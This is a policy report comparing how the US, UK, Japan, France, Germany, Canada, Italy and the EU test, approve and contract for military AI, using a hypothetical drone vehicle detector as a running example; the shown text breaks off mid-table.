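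ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memo of 28 September 2026 in which the department applies this approach to counter-drone weapons. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. They must also use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, and they may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon. Testing is still required before use, but a partial result can be enough.

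A stricter instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, puts some duties into contracts. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must treat code written by AI as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. AI coding services need formal security approval, and their suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data to train public models and must let officials audit their use. The instruction covers AI only as a tool for writing software, so it does not require tests of how well an AI system performs in the field, such as how many trucks a detector finds.

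### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Congress's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which sets defence policy and authorises spending, became law on 18 December 2025. Its main provision on testing AI, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, and guidelines for evaluating models it is considering.

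The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, requirements for documenting how a model was developed, and security requirements. It must also set what the act calls "time periods for validating", which could mean limits on how long validation takes or on how long it lasts. The framework must let the department rely on assessments by other federal agencies, but the act makes no similar provision for private laboratories or allied governments. The depth of assessment should depend on the risk of the use.

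| Date | What section 1533 requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Secretary has set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary has named organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | The team has finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Secretary has assessed all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | The Secretary has named a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | The team closes |

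The Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, so if the team was set up on the last permitted day, the briefing was due by 1 July 2026. It is uncertain whether the department met the June deadline for setting up the team. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the duty, but it was published in April, before the deadline.

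The definition of a "major" system determines how far these requirements apply to weapons. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or the department's other work, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chat assistant on the department's network would probably qualify. The vehicle detector would not if forty analysts used it, however many targets depended on it. The act also excludes undeployed systems still in research or testing, so the compulsory assessment mostly covers products that the department has already bought and fielded. Section 1533 contains no waiver, but it sets no penalty if a system does badly.

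Two other sections deal with security. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover attacks such as model tampering and adversarial prompts, and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress on existing practice was due on 31 August 2026.

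The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more to suppliers. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI and then amend the department's procurement regulation, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. This applies to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a contract "or other agreement", which is broad enough to include prototype agreements. The framework covers the model's weights, its training data and the software used to evaluate it.

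Section 1513 requires the Secretary, where feasible, to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which already makes a contractor's security status a condition of award in some contracts. The section is therefore the most likely route in current American law to requiring suppliers of military AI to hold a certificate before they win contracts. Such a certificate would show that a supplier protects its model from theft and tampering, but not that the model performs well, so a supplier could hold one even if its detector missed half the trucks.

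Section 1513 sets no deadline for changing the regulation, though it requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of each security requirement, which gives officials a reason to keep the requirements light.

Section 1061 concerns reporting on autonomous weapons. Reports can alert lawmakers to a weapon they want to question, but they do not by themselves require a supplier to test anything or stop a unit from receiving the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's summary points to two further provisions that bear on testing. Section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain teams that attack systems during operational tests unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. Section 1532 forbids the department to buy or use AI from certain countries and companies, including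 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with case-by-case waivers. Congress was thus willing to make a model's origin a condition of purchase, and origin is much easier to check than performance.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The House and Senate have both proposed ways to deploy AI faster. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's bill of 4 June 2026 would create a framework meant to speed up the introduction, security approval and governance of AI models on the department's shared platforms. The bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in testing and procurement.

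MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's bill of 12 June calls for a department-wide system for deploying agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The bill would also standardise how the services approve systems on security grounds. That could mean that suppliers no longer have to prove the same thing several times, but it concerns security rather than performance.

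The House and Senate bills differ more clearly on autonomy. Section 917 of the Senate bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the House bill has no equivalent. The department is moving the same way without waiting for Congress. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command and a new buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. Testers inside such a command would know its needs well and could start early, but they would report to a commander who wants the weapon. Independent test offices exist to avoid that conflict of interest.

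Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House bill is more favourable to industry and the Senate bill imposes more reporting requirements. Both chambers worry that the department has not used the flexible buying powers Congress has already given it, so they seem unlikely to add a new test that suppliers must pass before winning a contract.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with the incident-reporting programme still in it. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, about a memo published on 3 December, suggests that the two chambers had still not settled whether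 to back the new command. The update of Directive 3000.09 does not depend on either bill, because the White House has already ordered it.

### Is a certificate a condition of award or of fielding?

None of these rules makes a performance certificate a general requirement for awarding a contract. The closest requirements apply at a different stage or cover something other than performance.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Moment | Waiver |
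|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior approvals | Officials developing or fielding autonomous weapons | Before formal development and before fielding | Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
| Manual 5000.101 | The department's testers | Operational testing | Open to the January memorandum's waiver power |
| Operational testing statute | Major programmes | Before production beyond the first small batches | Outside that waiver power |
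| Section 1533 | The Secretary | Major systems by 1 January 2028 | None in the section |
| Section 1513 | The Secretary, then suppliers | Once the procurement regulation or a similar measure requires it | None in the section, but officials must weigh costs |
| Section 1532 | The department's buyers | Purchase or use | Case by case |

Even for fielding, officials decide whether to approve an autonomous weapon by judging the evidence in front of them, and Directive 3000.09 does not require them to obtain a certificate.

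The rules above do not forbid a contracting officer from requiring a certificate for the detector in the solicitation, but they offer no standard clause to copy. A successor under pressure to field quickly could leave the requirement out of the next contract without breaking any of these rules.

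## What assurance do United Kingdom rules require from AI suppliers?

The British Ministry of Defence has one directive for nearly all of its AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It covers generative models, which the American manual on operational testing leaves out. Like the American instructions, it binds the ministry's own staff and applies to suppliers only through contracts. It uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended practice.

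Even the directive's compulsory duties allow some leeway. The cover note of November 2024 describes much of the directive as an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement has to understand the risk and plan how it will comply later. The ministry also committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review fell due in November 2026.

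The directive covers object detection software for intelligence and surveillance, so it applies to the vehicle detector. It also covers planning aids, autonomous systems and language models used in human resources. It excludes search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools whose output carries little risk. AI already in service should comply as far as possible, and its owners must assess the risk of any shortfall. When the ministry buys a robot or drone designed for civilian use, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for and test whether the AI performs worse in them.

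### The five risk ratings

Every use of AI must have a risk rating, which determines who approves it. The uses in the last column are invented, since the directive contains no worked examples.

| Rating | Who approves | A possible use of the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister | A drone attacks the trucks it finds without asking an operator |
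| Severe | As for critical | An operator confirms each attack but has only seconds to decide |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee | Analysts use the alerts to draw up target lists |
| Moderate | The command or agency that holds the budget, which may delegate | Alerts help decide where the next patrol flies |
| Minor | As for moderate | The detector sorts old footage for training courses |

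The rating combines the likelihood and impact of "ethical" risks, such as harm to civilians or unfair bias. It does not measure how well the system works, so a detector that misses half the trucks in old training footage could still rate as minor. Cost does not set the level either, so a cheap project may need to go to ministers if its risk is high enough. The ministry also gives special attention to AI with kinetic effects (physical force) and to novel or contentious uses.

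Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. For the detector, the main control is an analyst who checks each alert. If false alarms have led the analyst to stop checking, the true risk is higher than the rating, and the wrong official may have approved the system. A careful team would test the analysts before relying on them to lower the rating.

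### Following the vehicle detector through the process

Suppose the army wants the detector to help analysts draw up target lists, and rates the risk as major. The project team must assess the ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs alters the overall risk. The toolkit for this assessment is in Part 2 of the directive. Part 2 was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, one of a set of ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. Another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, gives some idea of the questions. Teams describe how the system might fail, who would suffer, how someone might misuse it, and what would happen if nobody used it. For the detector, an honest answer would mention that it could mistake farm vehicles for military trucks.

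The next step is the paperwork on the model, for which the Defence AI Centre, which provides technical guidance on AI across the ministry, has an AI Assurance Framework. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three parts of the framework: a model card template, a risk assessment process that matches the five ratings, and guidance on assurance questions. The ministry has arranged these questions by stage of the system's life, so the team would answer some before development and others before fielding.

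In 2026 the centre also published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* for developers and suppliers. *AI and Defence*, an article by Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's model cards as short documents that teams keep up to date. A system card covers the wider system in which the model runs. For the detector, that would include the drone, the camera and the analyst's screen. The handbook also maps the evidence teams should collect and the officials they should escalate problems to. Its legal and ethical content was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

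These cards could hold most of the information a truthful certificate needs, but the project team or supplier fills them in, and no outside body has to sign them.

The testing requirements are more demanding. The team must show that the detector works throughout its operating conditions, including at their limits and in realistic edge cases. If those conditions are daylight and 1,000 to 2,000 metres, the tests must include the last usable light and flights at exactly 2,000 metres. The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour beyond those limits, which a certificate limited to stated conditions would not cover. At night, for example, the detector might warn the analyst that its results are unreliable instead of showing an empty screen, which she could mistake for an empty road.

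A Ministry of Defence directive requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team to do the verification. That team need not come from another organisation, so a supplier could use its own staff. If the tests run on a different computer from the drone's, the army must analyse the differences and deal with them. The directive also requires performance targets, and confidence in the results must match the risk of failure. But it sets no pass mark, number of trials or confidence level, so one team might accept 29 flights without a failure while another requires 299, and both could claim to comply.

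If a project is rated major, a defence-wide body then uses this evidence to decide whether to approve the detector. The directive does not require a certificate, but it forbids the ministry from adopting AI when the problems of assuring it create too much risk. This rule could exclude some opaque models.

After fielding, the army must monitor both the environment and the detector's performance, each at an "appropriate" rate. The first check could reveal that patrols have moved into snow, and the second that recall has fallen for no obvious reason. After any retraining, the army must have the model's old abilities tested as well as its new ones, so a detector retrained on desert footage would also be tested on whether it still finds trucks in woodland. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until officials have reviewed it. Each command's board also sends the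 Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

### The AI Model Arena

Some testing can now happen before the ministry chooses a supplier. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, of 10 November 2025, announced a pilot platform on which the Defence AI Centre can compare up to 100 models at once. The centre developed the platform with Advai, a British AI company, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. It grew out of work in which the Royal Navy and Advai tested models from several suppliers side by side. The Arena assesses performance, reliability, robustness and security, using measures that draw on JSP 936 and other defence requirements. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models.

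A good score moves a supplier towards the ministry's innovation programmes, where buyers can investigate further. According to the announcement, the score does not replace fuller testing before deployment, but the Arena will eventually give "the same insight" as more intensive reviews in much less time. The second claim is hard to accept for a test meant to sort models before fuller testing begins.

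With so many entrants, some could also pass by luck. If 100 models all fell just short of the required success rate, about five would still pass a test with 95% confidence. Retesting the leading models on new footage would largely solve this and stop suppliers from using the feedback to tune their models to the test.

By September 2026 the ministry was using the Arena in a real competition. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* (2026), published on 3 September, invited suppliers of object detection software for autonomous drones that operate over land in a swarm. Stotles' *UK4 Notice* (2026), a tender-tracking service's copy of the notice, gives the value as £2.5 million. Only suppliers registered on the Arena could enter. The ministry planned to run the first stage from 16 September to 11 October and judge models on their performance "rather than on written proposals alone". Suppliers that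 got through would work with military users on more representative data until 30 October, and a third stage would follow in early 2027.

In this competition, an Arena result determines which suppliers may continue, but not whether the ministry accepts the software or whether a unit may fly with it. The notice contains no pass mark or risk rating, although the ministry planned to explain its evaluation approach to suppliers on 9 September. CSIS finds that the Arena still lacks permanent status and a defined way to use its results in monitoring after deployment. If the winning detector's recall falls in service, nobody is obliged to compare it with the score that won the contract.

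### Skills and practice

These arrangements depend on officials who can tell good evidence from bad, and the ministry is short of them. Each of its 17 commands and agencies has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation follows JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises these officers' first annual statements. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as at a "formative stage", and names the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in all the statements. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI at all.

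Because the organisations were reporting on themselves, their admissions of weakness are stronger evidence than their accounts of progress. According to the report, the senior officers check that governance exists but do not test or certify AI systems, so an officer's annual statement is not evidence that a particular detector works.

The House of Commons Defence Committee reached a similar view of the ministry's skills in its 2025 inquiry into AI capacity and expertise. According to CSIS, the committee found that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions and noted a shortage of AI staff. The ministry has begun to train commercial officers, including through a course called "How to buy AI". CSIS considers these efforts too small for the volume of purchases ahead, particularly since April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI.

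### Test duties that contracts already contain

British contracts already had ways of imposing tests before the AI policy. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 940* (2018), updated in April 2026, sets its policy on quality in acquisition, engineering and logistics support. JSP 936 requires staff to apply JSP 940 to AI, with quality planning that matches the system's risk and maturity. Quality assurance must also cover configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of each component is in use. For the detector, that would show whether the drones carry the version that passed the tests.

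Projects commonly set out the tests in an integrated test, evaluation and acceptance plan. The plan matches each requirement with the evidence that will satisfy it, so that supplier and buyer agree on that evidence before the trials begin. For the requirement to find nine trucks in ten, the detector's plan might specify 46 flights over a named range with at most one failure, an army officer as witness and a named official to sign the result. If the contract makes acceptance depend on completing the plan, a failed trial gives the ministry grounds to reject the software and withhold payment.

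This plan is the easiest place to add a certificate, because the ministry would only have to list the certificate among the required evidence. But such a plan normally ends at acceptance, when monitoring and retraining under JSP 936 begin.

### The gap between the directive and the contract

CSIS mainly criticises the ministry for not turning these later duties into contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions for intellectual property and technical data were designed for patents, designs and documents, and do not cover training data, model weights or evaluation data. CSIS also reports that contracts too often treat upkeep after delivery as an optional extra, so monitoring may depend on the supplier's goodwill. It proposes new standard clauses and a defence certificate modelled partly on Cyber Essentials, the security certificate that some suppliers already need. The brief gives no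 example of a contract that failed because it lacked such terms, so the extent of any harm is unknown.

The JSP 936 directive says contract conditions "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, so a team can consider access, decide against it and still comply. This is weaker than the "right of access" to weights, training data and evaluation code that CSIS describes at one point. The compulsory duties concern evidence. The Ministry of Defence requires its teams to make suppliers demonstrate that they are competent and justify confidence in any third-party software they use. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. Before the army reuses an existing model, the official who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information about its weaknesses and operating conditions. This duty is a good argument for demanding test data from a supplier,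 but it does not entitle the army to receive it.

The ministry had acknowledged much of this before CSIS published its brief. In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence reported that its organisations had a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms, and warned of fragmented and duplicated work without them. In response, it encouraged the senior officers to develop terms with their commercial teams and suggested that buyers use model cards and the government science and technology department's supplier questionnaires. Both are voluntary, so the army could write a retraining test into its contract for the detector while the navy buys the same software without one.

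## What do France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan require?

Japan has a guideline for checking AI during development, and France has a system for qualifying equipment, and AI has to fit into that system. In Germany, Canada and Italy, the clearest rules are the general ones for testing any equipment. All five states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under it, states should test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides who does the testing and what the supplier must contribute.

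### Japan

The Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency, part of Japan's Ministry of Defense, develops and buys most equipment for the Self-Defense Forces, the country's armed forces, and has its own test centres. The ministry itself issued the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), which sets out how officials should classify and review projects that use machine learning. The defence minister announced the guideline and gave a rapidly declining population as one reason for using more AI (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025).

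Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system that contains it. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk and the project office does its own assessment, for example at progress meetings. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review before work starts.

A vehicle detector that counts trucks from an unarmed drone would be low-risk. If its alerts steer a missile, the project needs the review. The detector is harder to classify if analysts copy its alerts into a target list on a separate computer, because the classification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Under the British directive, that use could well rate as major.

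Legal experts take part in the review. The planned system must be usable in compliance with international humanitarian law and Japanese law, and it must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. The ministry cancels any project that fails. This is stricter than the American directive, which lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon, but the Japanese ministry describes the second condition as current policy that it may revise.

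A project that passes becomes high-risk and goes through a technical review at several milestones, such as before the project starts and before design approval, testing and operation. Ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI carry out the review, consulting outside experts when necessary. They assess seven areas: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and legal compliance. For the detector, they would ask whether the tests used several measures, whether the data resembled real patrols from the early stages of development, and what stops analysts from relying too much on the alerts.

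The guideline sets no success rate, number of trials or confidence level. Bias, for example, must stay within "an acceptable level", which each project has to define. An appendix gives more practical help by listing 14 tools from a United States Department of Defense toolkit, including a nine-question test of users' trust, a library for simulating attacks on a model, and software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Testers could use the last of these to check whether the detector warns the analyst when a patrol moves into snow. The list is only an example, so a project office may choose other tools.

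The ministry also encourages its staff to lend prototypes to units, evaluate them in use and improve them before handing over responsibility for the risks. That would show how the detector performs with tired analysts and in bad weather earlier than a formal trial would.

The guideline has two limits as a basis for a certificate requirement. It covers projects from the concept stage to the end of research and development, and mainly prototypes, so the reviews would not cover a detector that the ministry buys as a finished product. It also has no contract clause. The ministry wants the guideline to make the process predictable for businesses, and reviewers check that somebody in the development organisation, "including businesses", is accountable and that the processes, data and algorithms behind the AI are clear enough for later verification. A company would have to supply much of that information,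 but the guideline gives officials no right to demand it.

The Japan Times identifies the same weakness, in that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much AI data companies disclose when intellectual property is at stake. It also questions whether the reviews are objective, since ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects.

Japan's civil government has gone further on contracts. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026) proposes revisions to the government's guideline on generative AI, which includes one check sheet for procurement and another for contracts. CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* reports that a government board approved version 2.0 on 12 June 2026, with stronger oversight and new procedures for high-risk projects. The guideline covers generative AI in public administration, so its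 check sheets were not written for a vehicle detector, but they show that Japanese officials already have a model for turning AI policy into contract terms.

The defence guideline was still in use in August 2026. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026) invited start-ups and other firms to propose AI for drones that will fly alongside the country's next fighter. The ministry cited the guideline's condition that humans must remain in the chain of command, and said this is difficult because jamming or bad weather may cut the link to the pilot, and the drone must still understand its surroundings, act sensibly and explain its reasons in ordinary language.

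Certification is already mandatory for these drones. A ministry directive on aircraft safety, dating from 1995 and last amended in May 2025, requires proof that automatic and autonomous functions conform to its standards. However, the ministry acknowledges in the call that conventional methods cannot provide sufficient proof for machine learning and that a new method needs to be established.

The call had a reference budget of about ¥602 million, and the ministry wants results by March 2029 for use in the drone's later design. Officials score proposals out of 100, with up to 30 points for being a start-up or similar company. Applicants also gain credit for a feasible plan for design, manufacture and testing, and for automating software tests, but no criterion specifically concerns a method for proving conformity. A strong proposal on autonomy could therefore win even if it put off the certification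 problem.

### France

France's armament directorate, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), buys most major equipment for the French forces and also qualifies it. Qualification is a formal decision that a system's design meets its requirements. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces lists DGA centres for missile tests, flight tests, land systems and information technology, among others, so the DGA has facilities to test both a drone and its software.

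Under a French circular of 20 December 2024 (DGA, 2025), the office that manages a project can ask the DGA's "technical authority" for an opinion on whether a system's risks to people and property are acceptable before declaring the system qualified. The engineers who give this opinion work independently of project teams, a safeguard that the Japanese review lacks.

The technical authority can be involved at four points. Before the purchase, the authority helps draft the safety requirements and include them in the contract. Before the design stage, it advises on how to qualify the system and what evidence it will need. Once the design and qualification tests are complete, it gives its opinion. It can do so again during service if a fault appears or the forces want to keep the equipment longer. The project office may repeat the whole process when the system changes.

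Like a truthful certificate, the opinion must state its scope, the engineers' assumptions, any limits or bans on use and, where necessary, a time limit, in language that non-specialists can understand. Military commanders can depart from the opinion when circumstances justify it, but they take responsibility and must inform the technical authority.

However, the opinion covers only the safety of the crew, the people operating the equipment and friendly troops nearby. A detector that misses half the trucks, or mistakes a farm vehicle for a military one, might pose no danger to any of them. The wider qualification would cover its accuracy, but the circular sets no method for judging it. The circular applies to software but never mentions AI.

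A project office may decide not to ask for the technical authority's opinion, but it must then record the decision and accept responsibility for safety. The technical authority also normally gives no opinion when the DGA buys an unmodified commercial product and uses it as the manufacturer intended. A commercial truck detector may not qualify for that exemption, because its manufacturer probably did not design it for a battlefield with smoke and camouflage.

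Under the circular, project offices must specify the safety requirements to the main industrial contractors and compile a file showing that the delivered equipment meets them. The DGA would only need to add AI performance requirements to this existing contract process.

France also has a dedicated defence AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which the government created on 1 May 2024. AMIAD's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) assigns its technical staff to label and, where appropriate, certify defence AI products. A quality and certification unit assesses the agency's own products and sets the method for evaluating external ones. The agency's director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI and can sign defence contracts.

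AMIAD's certification unit comes closer to a named certifying body for military AI than any other arrangement in the five states. But the instruction does not specify which products need a certificate, what the criteria are or whether a failed evaluation blocks a purchase. AMIAD also develops AI, so it may have to judge products that compete with its own. The official who runs its projects and answers for their deadlines also supervises the certification unit. The DGA separates these responsibilities, and AMIAD would need a similar separation before a rejected bidder could trust its verdict.

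The policy behind this predates the agency. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) set four principles for defence AI: preserving freedom of action and the ability to work with allies, relying on trustworthy and controlled AI, keeping systems resilient and easy to upgrade, and protecting a core of national sovereignty. The ministry also promised that operational military systems would always go through qualification before entering service, but this statement of intent does not specify what qualification would involve for a machine-learning model.

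The ministry's defence ethics committee later came closer to a certificate requirement. In its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, the committee said that AI systems should be tested, verified and validated, or even certified, for defined uses. The forces should review those checks as the systems and their uses change, at a frequency that suits the stakes. The committee also recommended matching the effort spent on qualification to the expected benefits and risks. Its opinions are advisory, so a supplier cannot rely on them and a project office can decline to follow them.

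More recent French policy has focused on speed. AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a ministry press release reposted on a veterans' association's website, reports that on 19 June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. EU law lets member states depart from ordinary purchasing rules to protect such interests. The ministry expects some purchases to take weeks instead of months, and has put AMIAD in charge of the new procedures.

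The decision defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. An armed drone's detector clearly fits this definition, but a detector that only sorts video for analysts may not. The announcement does not mention testing or qualification. Buying outside the ordinary tendering rules does not abolish the DGA's process, but a team trying to buy in weeks has less time to agree with the technical authority on the evidence beforehand.

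AMIAD, the agency that may issue the certificates, already manages a contract that could test that role. According to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, the ministry signed a three-year framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI, notified on 16 December 2025. The agreement is meant to help with data analysis, staff work and operational decisions. Each use would need its own evidence, for the same reasons that general-purpose models are hard to certify.

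### Germany

The Federal Office of Bundeswehr Equipment, Information Technology and In-Service Support (BAAINBw) buys equipment for the German armed forces and oversees the technical centres that test it: Trier for land vehicles, Manching for aircraft, Eckernförde for naval equipment, Greding for information technology and electronics, and Meppen for weapons and ammunition. For the vehicle detector, Greding could examine the software and Manching could examine the drone.

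German projects combine the supplier's evidence, the technical centres' results and trials by soldiers before officials approve equipment for use. A separate military aviation authority certifies aircraft. A contract could therefore require the supplier to provide test data and support a trial. If a detector performed poorly at night, officials could approve it for daylight use only.

Germany's rules cover equipment in general. The best-known German military text on AI, a 2019 position paper by the army's development office, describes how land forces might use AI and does not bind suppliers. The defence ministry may have unpublished instructions on testing AI, but companies cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen. Germany's procurement acceleration law is meant to speed up contracts, so any test criteria for AI would have to be ready before a purchase begins.

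Germany's technical centres already examine finished equipment, which the Japanese guideline leaves out. But a bidder would still need a public document that specifies, for instance, how many flights the detector must complete at dusk.

### Canada

In Canada, National Defence decides what the forces need, and the civil procurement department has handled most large contracts. In October 2025 the government launched the Defence Investment Agency, initially within the procurement department, to take over major purchases, starting with those above C$100 million. A detector bought as a modest software subscription would cost far less than that.

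Canada's Department of National Defence has its own airworthiness authority and engineering test establishments for aircraft, ships and other equipment. A new purchasing agency does not take over these laboratories, so it would still need National Defence to set and assess any AI tests in its contracts.

Canada's Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces published a joint AI strategy in March 2024, aiming to become "AI-enabled" by 2030. One of its five lines of effort covers ethics, safety and trust. The strategy is a plan for the department and binds suppliers only through their contracts.

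Canada's Treasury Board issued a binding federal rule on automated decisions in 2019. Departments must assess a system's impact, test its data for bias before using the system and, for the higher impact levels, obtain a review by outside experts. When they buy proprietary software, they must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and investigations. That right would be very useful to an army that wants to examine a supplier's detector.

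But the rule almost certainly doesn't apply to the detector. It covers administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit or a permit, and flagging a truck for an analyst is not one. The 2019 text also excluded national security systems. A personnel system that helped decide a soldier's claim would be much closer to the rule's purpose. So Canadian officials may have firmer contractual rights over software that processes benefit applications than over software that helps choose targets, unless the defence contract includes equivalent terms.

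### Italy

Italy's National Armaments Directorate manages defence purchases through technical directorates for land, naval, air and information systems. The air directorate also deals with military airworthiness. The armed services have experimental centres, including the air force's flight test centre at Pratica di Mare, near Rome.

Italian public contracts for goods and services normally include a conformity check before the final payment. Officials check the delivery against the contract's specifications, so this check could include an AI test without any new law, provided the contract sets a measurable target.

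Italy's defence ministry has an AI strategy but, like Canada's, it applies to suppliers only through contract terms. Italy's general AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, has been in force since 10 October 2025. It excludes the armed forces' activities for defence purposes, though they must still respect constitutional rights. This exclusion follows the approach of the European Union's AI law.

### The EU AI Act and dual-use products

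The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. France, Germany and Italy can therefore set their own rules for military AI or have none. The Act does not align the differing approval criteria that the European Defence Agency describes.

The word "exclusively" matters most to companies with both civil and military customers. If a firm builds the vehicle detector only for the German army, the Act doesn't apply. If the firm sells the same product to road authorities, the civil product has to comply, while the army's use of it remains exempt. If the army later lends its detector to the police to look for stolen lorries, the Act covers that use, and whoever puts the system to that use must make sure it complies. These rules also apply to American,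 British, Canadian and Japanese firms that sell AI systems on the EU market.

How much compliance requires depends on the civil use. Software that counts lorries for a planning study would probably face few duties, but software used as a safety component in managing road traffic is classed as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, its supplier will need technical documentation, risk management, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, and monitoring after the sale.

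An army buying the same detector could ask for a copy of that file in its contract, at little extra cost to the supplier. The file would help show how the firm trained the model and which versions it released. But it would describe the detector's performance in civil use, perhaps with a fixed camera above a motorway, and in many high-risk categories the supplier may assess its own compliance without an outside body. The army would still need to test the detector on hidden trucks seen from a moving drone.

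The Act places separate duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, including duties to document them. A developer that offers a model to the public still has those duties if it also sells the model to an army. France could therefore benefit from some civil documentation when it buys a commercial language model, even though military use of the model remains exempt.

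The exclusion does not stop a defence ministry from copying the Act's high-risk requirements into its own contracts. A dual-use supplier would then not have to prepare two different files, although the ministry would still have to set the military pass marks. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish such expectations, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. Neither the Japanese guideline nor the DGA circular contains such figures for AI.

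The table compares the five states with the United States and the United Kingdom. "Unconfirmed" means the ministry may have a rule on testing AI, so a bidder should ask for it.

| State | Who buys | Who tests or qualifies | Rule or policy on military AI | Does it reach suppliers through contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Military departments and defence agencies | Developmental and operational testers | Directive 3000.09 for weapons; Manual 5000.101 for operational tests | Only if officials write the duties into the contract |
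| United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence | Project teams, with separate verification staff | JSP 936 | Through terms that each project negotiates |
| France | DGA; AMIAD for some AI | DGA; AMIAD may certify AI products | AMIAD's 2024 instruction; advisory ethics opinion | Safety requirements do; neither AI text sets a standard clause |
| Germany | BAAINBw | Technical centres; aviation authority for aircraft | AI test rule unconfirmed | General test duties can, through the specification |
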